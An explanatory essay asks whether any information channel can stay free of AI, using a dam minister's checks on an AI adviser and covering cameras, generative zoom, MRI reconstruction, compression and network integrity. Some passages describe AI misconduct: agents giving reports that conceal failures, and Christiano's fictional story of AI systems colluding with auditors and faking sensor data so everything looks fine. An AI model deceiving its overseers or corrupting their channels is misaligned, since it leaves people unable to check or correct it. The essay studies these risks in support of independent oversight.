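# Whether any information channel can stay free of AI once AI runs through infrastructure

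## What an information channel is, and three meanings of "free of AI"

An information channel is the whole path by which news of an event reaches a person. It includes the sensor that registers the event, the programs that process and store the record, the network that carries it, the search that retrieves it and the words in which the person reads it. AI systems can work at each of these points, and increasingly they do. This is usually convenient, but it creates a problem for people who want to check advice they get from an AI system, because a check that has passed through AI may have the same fault as the advice. Whether any channel can avoid this problem depends on which parts of the path involve AI and on what "free of AI" means.

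Suppose a minister is responsible for a country's dams, and 4,000 gauges measure the water behind them. After a week of rain, her adviser, the AI system whose statements she wants to check, reports that all 4,000 read normal. The table shows how information about the water reaches her. In the last column, a learned model is a program whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules a programmer wrote.

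| Stage | What happens there | Where a learned model may act |
|---|---|---|
| Gauge | Water presses on a sensor, which puts out a voltage | Often nowhere; some gauges may smooth the signal with a trained filter |
| Logger | A small computer turns the voltage into metres and adds the time | Discarding readings that look like faults |
| Network | A radio, mobile or satellite link carries the numbers to the capital | Compressing data, repairing gaps in transmission |
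| Database | Servers store the numbers; a quality-control program flags odd ones | Estimating missing readings from neighbouring gauges |
| Search | A query picks out the records that seem to answer a question | Interpreting the question, ranking the results |
| Translation | Notes by dam keepers who write another language become readable | The whole step |
| Summary | Thousands of readings become one sentence | The whole step |

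The raw record is the sensor's output before any processing that adds or removes content. The minister never sees it. If each gauge reports every fifteen minutes, the country produces 384,000 readings a day, so she needs some program to process them, whatever she thinks of AI. If she distrusts the adviser's sentence, she can open the ministry's dashboard instead. That avoids the summary, but the dashboard draws on the same database. If a model filled last night's gaps there with plausible values, the dashboard and the adviser will agree because both rely on those values, regardless of what the water did.

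### Why the minister needs a check of her own

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires people to oversee high-risk AI systems. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) examines what such oversight requires. An overseer has to monitor the system and intervene when necessary, so she needs enough understanding to recognise that action is needed and enough control to carry it out. The minister has the control, since she can dismiss the adviser or send engineers to open the spillways, but she may never see a reason to use it. If she learns of the adviser's errors only through the adviser, she can correct only the errors it reports. She might notice a contradiction between Monday's report and Tuesday's, but she would miss a consistent falsehood. Gaube and colleagues say that badly designed oversight creates an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing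 harm but lack the means to prevent it.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) makes much the same point about AI agents, systems that carry out many steps on their own. It argues that keeping a human in the loop helps only "if the human can independently see into the loop". It is a position paper that relies on other people's studies, and it cites findings that agents sometimes give reports that conceal failures and that experienced developers come to treat an agent's stated plan as a reliable guide to what it will do. Those developers can at least open the code and run it, but the minister can't directly check a reservoir 300 kilometres away.

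According to the view philosophers call preemptionism, if the adviser is better at this than she is, she should adopt its verdicts without checking them and drop her own reasons. If it beats her judgement nine times in ten, for example, mixing in her opinion will make her wrong more often. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, grants the view's appeal but rejects it. Lange argues that users should defer by default to a system of proven reliability, but reconsider if the question lies outside the domain in which someone validated the system; if evidence points to systematic bias or recurring errors; if a comparably reliable authority, human or AI, disagrees; or if the user holds evidence that the system plausibly did not consider.

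The minister has to learn of each of these four cases somehow, and if all her news comes through the adviser, she may never hear of any of them. Establishing the adviser's track record of "nine times in ten" also required a channel that the adviser did not shape, because somebody had to compare the adviser's statements with the facts. So even a committed preemptionist needs such a channel, if only to know whom to defer to. Lange adds that people in AI-curated surroundings may find it nearly impossible to recognise that those surroundings have gone bad.

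### Christiano's story

*Another (outer) alignment failure story*, a 2021 work of fiction by Paul Christiano, gives the fullest picture of sensors and reports ceasing to inform people. Christiano researches AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what people intend. In the story, machine-learning systems run factories, investments and defence procurement so fast and in such detail that people start judging the results instead of the work. Early on, a factory colludes with the auditors who value its output. In a war game, drones let the enemy take a city as long as they can corrupt the communications out of it, so that everything looks fine from outside. People respond sensibly by penalising any fraud discovered later, auditing the auditors, and adding satellites and cameras until a hundred other cameras can see any attempt to tamper with one. This works as long as people understand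 what is happening in the world.

In the story, people stop understanding what the machines are doing before the data are falsified. By late in the story, machines have built the sensors and most of the communications network. Nobody can tell whether a factory makes widgets or weapons except by asking another machine-learning system, which was rewarded in training when no trouble was reported. Inspecting the factory helps little, because inspectors who take it apart find components whose purpose they cannot work out. Some AI auditors never find a problem, others always find one but cannot demonstrate it in terms a person would follow, and people grow numb to both. At the end, machines break into the sensors or destroy them and replace the data with "images of optimal news forever", and the change does not appear in any report.

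This scenario is not evidence that anything like it will happen. Christiano puts it at perhaps the 10th to 20th percentile on each of three counts: compared with what he expects, alignment is harder, society handles AI more competently, and the outcome is worse. The story centres on a transition of about three years, and he thinks a much slower one would be significantly less frightening because people would have time to solve the problems. A reader asked why no inspection system would expose the plot to earn a large reward. Christiano answered that the plot would have to look harmless to people even after someone had pointed out every catch in it, and he counted this among the big ways the story is gloomier than his default view.

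One part of it applies to the minister even without any of those assumptions. Adding sensors makes a check more reliable only as long as someone knows who built them, what handles their output and how they might fail together.

### Absence, tamper-evidence and separation

Someone who asks for a channel free of AI may want any of three things. The strictest is *absence*, which means that no learned model acts anywhere in the channel. *Tamper-evidence* is weaker and allows AI to handle the record, as long as anyone who checks can detect an alteration. *Separation* is weaker still and allows AI to be present, as long as the adviser does not control it and it is not prone to the same errors as the adviser.

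The three standards run from strict to lenient in how much AI they allow, but a channel that meets a stricter one can still fail a more lenient one. Suppose a dam keeper reads the water level off a painted staff, pencils it into a logbook and drives the book to the capital. No learned model acts on that path, so the minister has absence, but someone could change the figure on the way without her knowing. If gauges instead sign their readings, by the method described below, she can detect any alteration even when AI transmits, stores and retrieves them. But if the adviser runs the search, it controls which signed readings she sees, and the channel fails on separation. She might also hire a foreign contractor whose own model estimates water levels from satellite pictures. That could give her separation, but neither of the other two, and only if the contractor's model does not err on the same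 days as the adviser, which would have to be measured.

Tamper-evidence rests on two tools from cryptography. The first, a *hash*, is a short fingerprint of a file. A hash function turns a file of any length into a string of fixed length, commonly 256 bits, which fits in 64 characters. Changing one digit in one of the day's 384,000 readings produces a completely different hash. Some files must share a hash, since there are more possible files than hashes, but for a sound function nobody knows a practical way to find two that do. So if the minister writes down the hash of Monday's file on Monday evening, she can compute it again on Friday and compare. If the hashes match, she knows the file has not changed since Monday. If they differ, she knows that something changed, but not what. The method fails if the only copy of the hash travels with the file, because whoever changes the file can compute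 a new hash and replace the old one.

A *digital signature* avoids that difficulty by using a pair of long numbers called keys, one that the gauge keeps secret and one that is public. To sign a reading, the gauge computes the reading's hash and combines it with the secret key to produce a code, the signature. Anyone with the public key can confirm that the holder of the secret key signed this exact file. If someone alters the reading, the check fails, and without the secret key nobody can make a new signature that passes. The minister must still get the public key from a source she trusts, because an adviser that supplied both the readings and the key could have signed everything itself. A valid signature shows only which key was used to sign the file and that the file has not changed since. It doesn't show whether the water really stood at that level, or whether someone has copied the secret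 key out of the gauge.

### Altering, selecting and staging

That last gap matters because changing a record is only one way to mislead the person who reads it. *Altering* means changing 41.8 metres to 39.8 in the database, and checking the signatures would reveal the change. *Selecting* means choosing which records arrive. If ten reservoirs are dangerously high, the adviser can send the minister readings from the other 3,990 or, more subtly, a "representative sample" of fifty that excludes the ten, and every signature will be valid. If she asked for the full set and knew the right total, she could discover by counting that ten readings were missing, but counting wouldn't show her that a sample had left them out.

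*Staging* means arranging the scene that the sensor records. For example, someone could lower the gauge's probe into a tank of still water at the normal depth. The gauge would then sign an accurate reading of the wrong water, and later steps in the channel would have no error to detect. Hashes and signatures don't prevent this, and neither does removing every learned model from the path.

None of this requires a plot, since gap-filling programs alter data and relevance rankings select it as part of their ordinary job, and people did all of this before AI. The upper reservoir of the Taum Sauk pumped-storage plant in Missouri, which held 1.5 billion gallons behind a rockfill dike, failed on 14 December 2005. Rogers and Watkins, of the Missouri University of Science and Technology, list among the causes sensors that malfunctioned or that people had wrongly programmed or placed. The primary instruments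 had been giving false readings, and someone had changed the program so that it reported a lower level than they measured. The backup probes, meant to stop the pumps if the water rose too high, sat above the lowest point of the parapet wall, so the water could overflow before it reached them. The program also required both probes to trip before it would stop the pumps. In the minister's terms, one part of the channel altered the reading and another measured at the wrong place, much as a staged gauge would. This happened without AI, so even a channel from which AI is absent still needs checking against the actual water level.

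### What later processing cannot add

One mathematical result holds for every channel described so far. Let X be the event, say the level of a reservoir. Let Y be the record that the sensor made of it, and Z whatever someone later produces from the record. The mutual information I(X;Y) measures, in bits, how much a person's uncertainty about X falls on average once she knows Y. If Z comes from Y alone, then

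I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y).

This is the data processing inequality, and the proof is short. One can split the information that Y and Z together carry about X in two ways:

I(X;Y,Z) = I(X;Y) + I(X;Z|Y) = I(X;Z) + I(X;Y|Z).

The term I(X;Z|Y), which measures what Z adds about X once Y is known, is zero because Z came from Y alone. That leaves I(X;Y) = I(X;Z) + I(X;Y|Z). Since the last term cannot be negative, I(X;Z) cannot exceed I(X;Y). The two are equal only if Z keeps everything in Y that bears on X.

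Suppose the reservoir's level is equally likely to be in any of four bands, which makes two bits of uncertainty. A logger that records only "upper half" or "lower half" passes on one bit. A model with only the logger's entry to work from may report the level to the centimetre, but its report still gives the reader at most one bit of information about the actual level.

In *Randomness Conservation Inequalities; Information and Independence in Mathematical Theories* (2026, first published in 1984), Levin proves a counterpart for single objects rather than averages over many. He summarizes it this way: "Torturing an uninformed witness cannot give information about the crime!" A processing step can still produce something new. As *Destruction is a General Strategy to Learn Generation* (2026) explains, a step generates information whenever one message could have turned into several different ones,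 but that information is irrelevant to anything earlier in the chain. If the adviser could have worded its sentence in ten ways, the choice among them is new information about the adviser.

The theorem assumes that Z is computed from Y alone. A trained model also uses its weights, W, the numbers it learned in training, so the limit becomes I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y,W). A model trained on twenty years of readings from a river may estimate a missing reading very well. But the added detail comes from other days on that river, or from other rivers, so the estimate is least trustworthy on a day unlike any of them, which is the kind of day that matters most to a minister of dams.

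*Rethinking Image Processing for the Age of AI* (Qiu, 2026) develops this point for images. If two different scenes would produce the same observation, no network, however deep or large, can determine which one was there, and a program that picks one "must inject additional knowledge". Qiu distinguishes content supported by the evidence from content supported by the prior, which is what the program assumed or learned beforehand, and treats the difference as one of degree. One can test this by holding the measurement fixed, changing the learned prior or the random seed, and seeing which features change. The same test would work on last night's missing gauge readings. If five gap-filling models of equal quality give five different levels for one dam, the figure in the database depends more on the models than on the actual water level.

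A serious objection to relying too heavily on the inequality is that it assumes a reader with unlimited computing power. In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) cite AlphaZero, a program that learned superhuman play from the rules of a game and no human examples. By the classical measures it learned almost nothing, since the rules and the training procedure are both simple to describe. They take this as a sign that the classical measures miss something, and argue that computation can create information for an observer with limited resources. *Are We Ready for AI-Driven Discovery?* (2026) makes a related point about physics, that processing adds nothing in the absolute sense but can reveal structure that a limited observer could not have reached.

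The minister can learn very little from 384,000 numbers on her own. A summary that picks out the one reservoir rising faster than its neighbours gives her something she would not have found in a month of reading, and the inequality is no argument against using it. But the same limits prevent her from telling from the summary whether the gauge measured the rise or a model estimated it after the gauge stopped reporting at midnight. To find out, she needs access to the raw record for that dam and some reason to believe that the record she gets is the raw one.

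## Cameras, scanners and other sensors that compute what they show

A gauge's raw record is a single voltage, while a phone camera's is a grid of millions of numbers that nobody would recognise as a picture until the phone computes one from them. If the minister doubts one reading, she can ring the keeper at that dam, who photographs the painted staff from the crest and sends her the result. She can then read the level herself, but from an image the phone has computed. *Neural Field Representations of Mobile Computational Photography* (2025) puts the number of steps between the light hitting the sensor and the photo appearing on the screen at more than a dozen.

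### From light to file

Traditionally these steps followed fixed rules. *Mobile Computational Photography* (Delbracio, Kelly and colleagues, 2021) describes the usual sequence. The lens focuses light onto a sensor about 5 by 4 millimetres in size, a grid of photodiodes that turn light into electric charge. Photodiodes register brightness but not colour, so the manufacturer puts a red, green or blue filter over each one. The raw record therefore holds one number per pixel, for one colour, typically on a scale of 1,024 steps. The phone then subtracts the small signal that the sensor produces even in darkness and brightens the corners, where less light arrives. It also replaces any pixel that the factory marked as defective with an estimate from its neighbours, which adds a value the sensor did not measure, even though no learned model is involved.

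*Demosaicing* estimates the two colours missing at every pixel. For a pixel with only a red value, the program estimates green from the surrounding green pixels, giving more weight to similar-looking neighbours so that edges stay sharp. Delbracio and colleagues point out that the camera therefore invents two of every three colour values in the picture. Because the estimates come from nearby pixels, a rule of this kind may give a thin wire a false colour, but it has no stored examples of digits or faces to draw on.

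Most phones also merge several frames. The camera app can start storing frames as soon as it opens. When the user presses the button, the app picks a frame from close to that moment as its base and aligns the others with it. HDR+, the method Google put on its Nexus and Pixel phones, merges two to eight raw frames before demosaicing. If nothing moves, averaging *n* frames divides the random noise by √*n*, so eight frames leave a little over a third of it. Because something usually does move, HDR+ works on small tiles and follows another fixed rule: where a tile differs from the base frame by more than noise would explain, it keeps mostly the base. Everything in the merged frame comes from light that the sensor received, though over a fraction of a second.

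Next, the phone removes noise. The better classical methods search the same picture for patches that resemble a noisy one and average them with it. The phone then adjusts colour and brightness using tables that specialists tune by eye, sometimes differently for different markets. Finally, it sharpens edges, enlarges the crop if the user has zoomed in, and compresses the result into a file.

Learned models can replace any of these steps, but those used near the end are the most likely to invent content. *Addressing Image Authenticity When Cameras Use Generative AI* (Masud, Punnappurath and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Samsung and the University of Toronto, singles out digital zoom and low-light enhancement. According to the paper, the risk depends on how the makers trained the network. A *reconstruction loss* penalises each pixel's difference from the true picture, while a *generative loss*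 penalises output that does not look like a real photograph.

Suppose a smudge on the keeper's staff is equally likely to be a 3 or an 8, and take one pixel that is white (0) in a 3 and black (1) in an 8. A network that minimises squared error does best with 0.5, which gives an average squared error of 0.25, compared with 0.5 for a guess of 0 or 1. So it produces grey, and the minister sees a blur. A generative loss penalises the grey, because painted digits in real photographs do not have half-strokes, and favours a crisp 3 or a crisp 8, either of which would look certain to her. Producing that crisp digit is generative reconstruction, in which a model fills in detail from what it learned in training rather than from the signal it received.

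### Samsung's Moon photographs

In March 2023, a Reddit user, ibreakphotos, tested a Samsung phone known for detailed pictures of the Moon. According to PetaPixel's *Samsung Accused of Faking Zoomed Photos of the Moon with AI* (2023), the user blurred a photograph of the Moon to remove its detail, displayed it on a computer screen and photographed the screen with the phone. The phone's picture showed features that were not visible on the screen. If the blurring really had removed them, the data processing inequality implies that they came from something already in the phone.

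Samsung described the processing as "detail enhancement" and, according to Android Authority's *Do Galaxy phones take fake Moon photos?* (2023), insisted that it did not overlay images on Moon shots. TechRadar's *Samsung denies that its S23 Ultra Space Zoom moon photos are fake* adds that the company promised to improve its Scene Optimizer software to reduce confusion between photographing the Moon and photographing an image of it. Even if Samsung's denial is true, some of the detail in a shot may not have come from the sensor, because a neural network can encode the Moon's appearance in its weights without storing a picture of it.

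The evidence was also weaker than the publicity suggested. IBTimes UK's *Samsung Galaxy S23 Ultra accused of capturing fake moon photos* reports that Tom's Guide repeated the test and got a fuzzy Moon. Different software versions might explain the different result, but ibreakphotos had not said which version they had used.

The Moon always turns nearly the same face to the Earth, so the detail a learned model adds from its training will usually be right. The photograph can then be a good likeness and still be poor evidence of how the Moon looks tonight. If a new crater appeared, the picture might show the old surface. Similarly, a model trained on many water staffs could draw the keeper's staff very well and still misplace this evening's water level, which is what the minister wants to know.

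### Generative zoom on Google's phones

Google has been open about doing something similar. Its Pixel 10 Pro (August 2025) extended the zoom to 100x using a diffusion model, which Google's *10 things to know about the camera on Pixel 10* describes as the first in its camera app. A diffusion model learns to turn noise into images by training on pictures with added noise. Android Authority's *The Pixel 10 Pro's 100x zoom is Google's most controversial use* (2025) contrasts this with Google's earlier zoom, which used tiny shifts between frames to sample the scene between pixels and recover real detail.

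The Pixel 10 Pro's longest lens magnifies five times, so a 100x picture uses a twentieth of the frame's width and a twentieth of its height, or one pixel in 400. An AI model starts from the shapes and colours in that crop and, according to Google's *See Pixel 10 Pro's new zoom tech in action*, "fills in the rest of the missing information".

Android Authority ran a diffusion upscaler (not Google's) eight times on one low-resolution face with the same settings and got eight slightly different people. This is Qiu's test, which holds the measurement fixed and varies the random seed. The model supplied the parts of the face that changed. Google processes people in photos differently from other subjects for this reason. The phone also keeps the unprocessed photo and records the use of AI in the file.

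The Pixel 11 Pro raised the limit to 120x in August 2026, and testers have since compared its pictures with the objects themselves:

- Bhutani (2026), in *The Pixel 11 Pro's 120x zoom is ridiculous*, could read a sign across a large park lawn that was barely visible to the eye. The same building's window panes acquired a faint pattern that they did not have. The lettering on a can across a dim room, and on a distant road sign in poor light, came out as gibberish.
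- The tester for Spider's Web's *Tak Pixel 11 Pro halucynuje na zdjęciach. Zoom 120x tworzy alternatywny świat* (2026) photographed a window in an abandoned building at a Polish mine. The picture showed glass with horizontal ridges. He walked up to the window and found a quite different texture.
- Báo Lâm Đồng's *Công nghệ Super Zoom 120x trên Google Pixel 11 Pro XL* relays a PCMag test in which a reporter photographed a small figurine from about 12 metres, then again from the same place the next day. The second picture had larger eyes, a smaller arm joint and a slightly deformed left leg.

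These are reviewers' anecdotes and give no error rate, but they suggest that the zoom works best where the sensor has already captured most of the letter or carving. The ridged glass is in a way a worse failure than Bhutani's gibberish, which nobody would act on, because the glass looks carefully observed and nothing in the picture distinguishes it from the readable sign.

Google does warn users. Báo Lâm Đồng reports that they have to download the model separately, and that the camera then displays a message that results may be inaccurate. Spider's Web praises the clear icon in the gallery and notes that users can open the version without generative AI, though at 120x it is a blur. But owners posted remarkably crisp photographs after a partial lunar eclipse in late August, and *Pixel 11 Pro Owners Are Roasting Its AI Pro Zoom Feature* (Kellen, 2026) reports that many of them did not know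 the phone had partly made up what the pictures showed. If the photographer can miss the warning, the minister, who receives the picture in a message, is even less likely to know.

### Recovering the picture from before the AI step

Changes to text are the most troubling for evidence. In examples that Masud and colleagues picked by hand, AI enlargement turned the characters "GQB" on a licence plate into "608" and the word "mail" into "mall". A low-light enhancer made a QR code unreadable. They point out that a camera could produce an image with the wrong plate number, and that the image could end up in court as evidence against the owner of that plate.

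The proposed remedy is to store in each photo the information needed to undo the AI step. At the moment of capture, the camera still has the picture from before that step, so it can train a very small network to convert the finished picture back. This network takes up 180 kilobytes and is saved in the image file. A much larger network without such per-photo information did nearly as well on natural images but far worse on text and dark scenes, because many different originals can produce the same enhanced picture, and the picture doesn't show which one was real.

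This is a laboratory result. The team used public image collections because phone makers do not release their intermediate pictures. Training took about three seconds per image on a desktop graphics processor. The recovered picture is an approximation computed by another learned model, and the paper does not cover how to protect the stored data against tampering. Keeping the earlier picture itself, as Google does, is simpler and gives the minister a better check, provided the keeper sends both pictures.

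### When the phone's effects imitate a fingerprint

Investigators can often tell which camera took a photograph, because each photodiode responds slightly more or less strongly than its neighbours and this pattern recurs in every picture. In the usual model,

Y = (1 + K)X + Θ,

where for each pixel Y is the recorded value, X the incoming light, K the sensor's fixed deviation and Θ other noise. An investigator takes many pictures from one camera, subtracts a smoothed copy of each and combines the remainders into an estimate of K. She then looks for the same pattern in the disputed picture. In a validation on over a million images from 6,896 cameras, this found 97.6% of true matches with about one false match in 100,000.

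*Apple's Synthetic Defocus Noise Pattern* (Vázquez-Padín, Pérez-González and Pérez-Miguélez, 2025) shows that Apple's portrait mode can defeat the method. The phone estimates how far away each part of the scene is, outlines the person with help from a neural network and blurs the rest. Blurring also removes the background's natural noise, which would make the background look odd beside the sharp face, so the software adds artificial noise. It derives that noise from a fixed pattern shared by phones of the same model and system version. The team found seven such patterns in 2,298 portraits from 36 iPhone models.

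If the investigator's reference pictures include portraits, her estimate of K picks up Apple's pattern, and portraits from other people's iPhones then match it. In three comparisons, the standard method wrongly matched between 66% and 100% of the pictures from other phones. Vázquez-Padín and colleagues cut this to between 1% and 9% by locating Apple's pattern and masking those regions, but their method missed up to a fifth of the true matches. Investigators can also use the pattern to identify which iPhone models and iOS versions could have produced a picture.

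The artificial noise does not appear to come from a learned model. The network only helps decide where the blur goes. An ordinary cosmetic effect caused the failure of a test that seemed to give physical evidence of a photo's origin, and investigators could correct for the effect only after someone had worked out how it was produced. If the minister needs to know that a photo came from the keeper's phone, a signature made inside the camera would be better evidence than the sensor's flaws.

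### Medical scans

A doctor reading a magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) scan generally cannot check it by looking at the body part directly, as one can check a phone photo against the scene. The image has to be computed from the scanner's raw data. Magnets and radio pulses make hydrogen nuclei in the body emit a faint signal, which coils pick up. Each number in the raw data gives the strength of one pattern of stripes, with a certain width and direction, across a whole slice of the body. If the scanner has collected the full set of numbers, a fixed formula called the inverse Fourier transform adds up the stripes to produce the image.

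Collecting the full set takes time, during which the patient has to lie still, so scanners skip part of it. Write *x* for the slice and *A* for the scan, so that the data are *y* = *Ax*. Once the scanner skips measurements, there can be patterns *z* that leave no trace in the data, which means *Az* = 0. Then

A(x + z) = Ax,

and a slice with *z* in it gives exactly the same record as a slice without it. Software has to choose between them on some assumption. An older approach, compressed sensing, assumes that the image has a simple description, such as smooth areas with few edges. A learned method assumes that it resembles the training scans. Comparing the finished image with the raw data exposes some errors, but never an invented or missing *z*.

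In *On Instabilities of Deep Learning in Image Reconstruction and the Potential Costs of AI* (2020), Antun, Renna and colleagues tested six neural networks of that period that reconstruct MRI or CT images. They first searched by computer for the tiny input changes that would do the most damage, and found some that were almost invisible but produced severe false structures in the image. They then added small details of a kind absent from the training data, such as letters and symbols, to stand in for a tumour. Some networks blurred or lost these details. Finally, they supplied more measurements than the networks had trained on, which ought to help, but some images got worse.

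One objection is that the worst of these changes came from a deliberate search, whereas a scanner's noise is not chosen to cause errors. Genzel, Macdonald and März, in *Solving Inverse Problems with Deep Neural Networks* (2020), also disputed the finding itself. They attacked standard networks in the same way, compared them with a classical method of proven stability, and found the networks resilient. Gottschling, Antun and colleagues in effect replied in *The Troublesome Kernel* (2025), whose title refers to the set of all undetectable patterns *z*. They prove that a method which performs too well on some images, given what the data contain, can carry details from one image into another, and that such errors, where they occur, are not rare. The dispute is therefore partly about particular networks, which can improve, and partly about a limit that no network removes.

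Clinical results are more encouraging. For *Deep Learning Reconstruction Enables Prospectively Accelerated Clinical Knee MRI* (2023), Johnson, Lin and colleagues scanned 170 patients twice, once with the conventional protocol and once with a faster one that relied on a learned model. The faster protocol cut scan time nearly in half. Six radiologists read both sets of scans and rated the faster ones higher for image quality. The two were equivalent for detecting torn ligaments, torn menisci and damaged cartilage. Patients benefit from the shorter scans, but the study did not show better diagnosis. It was also too small to rule out rare failures. If the software erased an abnormality in one of every thousand patients, a study of 170 would probably include no example.

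Hospitals usually archive the finished images and discard the raw data, so a doctor who later suspects that the software added or removed something cannot recompute the image to check.

### Sensors that output only a description

Some sensors are designed to discard what they record within milliseconds. Sony's IMX500, announced in 2020, is an image sensor that joins a layer of pixels to a second chip with memory and a processor for neural networks. Its owner can set it to output an ordinary image, a cropped part of one, or only the model's conclusion, such as how many people are in view and where they stand. Sony says the last option saves bandwidth and power and protects privacy, since no picture of anyone leaves the sensor.

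Those are good reasons in a shop or a street, but the same setting on a sensor over a spillway would send the minister only the words "gate closed". If the model had mistaken fog for a closed gate, there would be no picture to check, and a signature would confirm only that the words came from this sensor. The same sensor can also deliver the picture along with the model's output, as it does in a small camera for the Raspberry Pi, a hobbyist computer. So whoever configures the device decides whether a raw record survives.

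### Cameras that leave the AI out

A few products reduce this processing. In August 2024, Halide, an iPhone camera app, added a mode named Process Zero. The mode takes a single frame, skips Apple's merging, noise removal and learned enhancement, and saves the raw file next to the finished picture. The pictures are grainier and turn out poorly in the dark.

The phone still has to correct the sensor's known defects, estimate two of the three colours at each pixel, balance the colours for the light, fit the brightness range to a screen and compress the file. All of that can follow fixed rules. The iPhone's own software can also set focus and exposure before the shot, sometimes using face detection, unless the user sets them manually. The mode therefore brings the picture close to absence of AI in the strict sense, with a small exception for automatic focus and exposure.

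Process Zero cannot make up for the lack of a long lens. Delbracio and colleagues estimate that a phone's small lens opening admits about a hundredth of the light that a typical single-lens reflex camera collects, and they note that such cameras still ran comparatively simple software in 2021. If the keeper needs to photograph the staff from far away, a long lens captures more real detail, whereas generative zoom fills in detail the phone did not capture. Without a long lens, a Process Zero photo would show the minister a smudge where the digit should be. She could then ask the keeper to walk down and retake the picture from close by, but a crisp 8, possibly invented, would give her no reason to ask.

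## Compression and transmission

After the keeper retakes the picture from close by, he still has to send it 300 kilometres to the capital, and he may also ring the minister to tell her the level. If he sends the picture as a file, the network should deliver exactly the bits that left his phone, and her phone can check that it did. A voice call instead carries a much smaller description of the sound, which her phone uses to build a similar sound. This process changes the sound by design, and she has no original to compare the result with.

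### Checking at the two ends

The argument for letting the receiver check data is older than the web. In *End-to-End Arguments in System Design*, Saltzer, Reed and Clark (1984) describe a program that copies a file from computer A to computer B. A's disk may return wrong data, software at either end may miscopy it, a processor or its memory may fail briefly, the network may lose or change parts of the file, and either computer may crash. A perfect network would remove only one of these dangers. They propose storing a checksum, a short number computed from the contents, with the original file. After B writes its copy to disk, it reads the copy back, recomputes the checksum and sends the result to A. If the two numbers differ, A sends the file again. The end-to-end argument is that only the programs at the ends can do the complete check, and once they do, nobody has to trust the steps between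 them.

Networks at MIT checked data on every hop between gateways, the computers that passed data from one local network to another, so programmers assumed that the data arrived intact. But nothing protected the data inside a gateway, and one gateway began to swap a pair of bytes about once in every million bytes. Over time it corrupted source files of an operating system, and their owners had to correct them by hand from old printouts.

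Saltzer and colleagues still see value in making the network itself reliable. If it loses one message in a hundred, a file of a hundred messages arrives complete only 37% of the time, so repairs along the way prevent many repeat transfers. They call such repairs a performance enhancement, and an AI system that manages a network can fill the same role. It may make the transfer faster or slower, but the file counts as delivered only if it passes the check at the ends.

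A plain checksum detects accidental changes, but someone who changes the file on purpose can change the checksum too. *Authenticated encryption* prevents this with a secret key that only the two phones hold. The keeper's phone encrypts the message with the key, then uses the key to compute a tag, usually 128 bits long, from the encrypted message. The minister's phone computes the tag again with its own copy of the key and rejects the message if the tags differ. A forger guessing a 128-bit tag has about a 1 in 3.4 × 10³⁸ chance of success per attempt. The phones can also number their messages and include the number in the tag calculation, so that the receiving phone can detect repeated or missing messages.

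The minister still has to make sure she shares the key with the keeper and not with somebody in between. A valid tag shows her that the message came from the keeper, but it can't prove this to anyone else, because both phones can compute one. To convince a court, the keeper would have to add a digital signature.

A network run entirely by AI could therefore delay the keeper's message, drop it, reroute it, or record who wrote to whom, when, and how long the message was. It couldn't change 41.8 metres to 39.8 without the minister's phone detecting the change. Because it can't read the messages, it also couldn't easily pick out alarming readings to delete unless their size or timing gave them away, as happens when a gauge reports more often as the water rises. If every gauge sends a message of the same length every fifteen minutes, size and timing don't reveal which readings are alarming, and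 the minister can see at once when a message is missing.

### AI in the mobile network

Mobile networks mostly use AI to decide how to move data. 3GPP, which writes the standards for mobile networks, included learned models in Release 18 for saving energy, balancing load between cells and choosing when to hand a moving phone from one mast to the next. Release 19, completed in 2025, added models that help predict which radio beam will reach a phone best and work out where the phone is. A bad prediction slows or drops the connection, or shortens battery life.

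Neural receivers, which companies and researchers are testing, work more directly with the content. They use a learned model to estimate the transmitted bits from a distorted radio wave. But 5G adds check bits to every block, 24 for all but small blocks, and the receiver requests the block again if they don't match. About one in 17 million random errors passes a 24-bit check, and it would then also have to pass the authentication check on the encrypted message.

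Neither safeguard covers content that the network is allowed to open. On an ordinary phone call, the operators' equipment may decode the voice and encode it again in another format. Encryption between the keeper's phone and the minister's prevents this, but it can't undo changes made before the message was encrypted. Messaging apps commonly shrink a photo before encrypting it, so an encrypted chat may deliver an exact copy of a picture that the app has already altered.

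### The scanners that changed numbers

Compressing an image can change its content even without AI. In July 2013 David Kriesel, a German computer scientist, scanned a construction plan on a Xerox copier and found a room labelled 14 square metres beside a smaller one labelled 22. In *Xerox scanners/photocopiers randomly alter numbers in scanned documents*, he also shows a cost table in which a 65 became an 85. Someone noticed only because the costs should have been in ascending order. The false digits were sharp and well placed. One model of copier made the same errors every time, while another produced different numbers on each run.

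The Xerox machine changed digits even with text recognition switched off, because of how it compressed the page. It cut the page into small patches, grouped those that looked alike, stored one patch from each group and pasted it wherever the others had been. If the matching was too loose, it grouped a 6 with 8s and reproduced the 6 as a perfect 8. The file format, JBIG2, has a lossless mode that also stores the difference between each patch and its substitute, so the reader's computer can restore the original exactly, but Xerox's machines left out that correction.

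Xerox at first told customers to choose a higher quality setting, the factory default. Kriesel then reproduced the fault at that setting, and the company confirmed an eight-year-old software bug that could affect every compression mode. In late August, Xerox began releasing patches for hundreds of thousands of machines. In March 2015, Germany's federal office for information security banned JBIG2 for archives.

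The software fixes could not repair old scans. Where a scan reuses an image patch, the file doesn't show which character was on the paper, and anyone who has thrown the paper away can't find out. If a dam's logbooks from those years survive only as scans from such a machine, the minister can't tell which digits match the originals.

### Pictures rebuilt by a trained decoder

A learned codec is a pair of neural networks that compress a file and rebuild it. It can draw on everything in its training data, whereas a Xerox copier could only paste in shapes from the same page. The first network turns a picture into a short list of numbers, the program rounds and packs them tightly, and the second network produces a picture from them. JPEG AI, a recent image standard, works this way. Some other codecs, still mainly in research, use a generative model as the second network, which replaces missing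 texture with convincing new texture.

Hofer and Böhme (2024), in *A Taxonomy of Miscompressions*, searched 552 pictures reconstructed by AI codecs for details that a person would describe differently from the original. In one picture, the number 2264-7668 had become 2254-7664, and a text-recognition program also read the wrong digits. An ordinary JPEG of the same file size was so blotchy that nobody would have trusted the digits. In other pictures, an 8 became a 6, a braking car lost its brake lights, and the people in a park disappeared. Hofer and Böhme did not measure how often such errors occur. Pictures of a single large object against a plain background were less affected. One of the two codecs they studied most closely tended to garble text visibly, which they consider the safer kind of failure.

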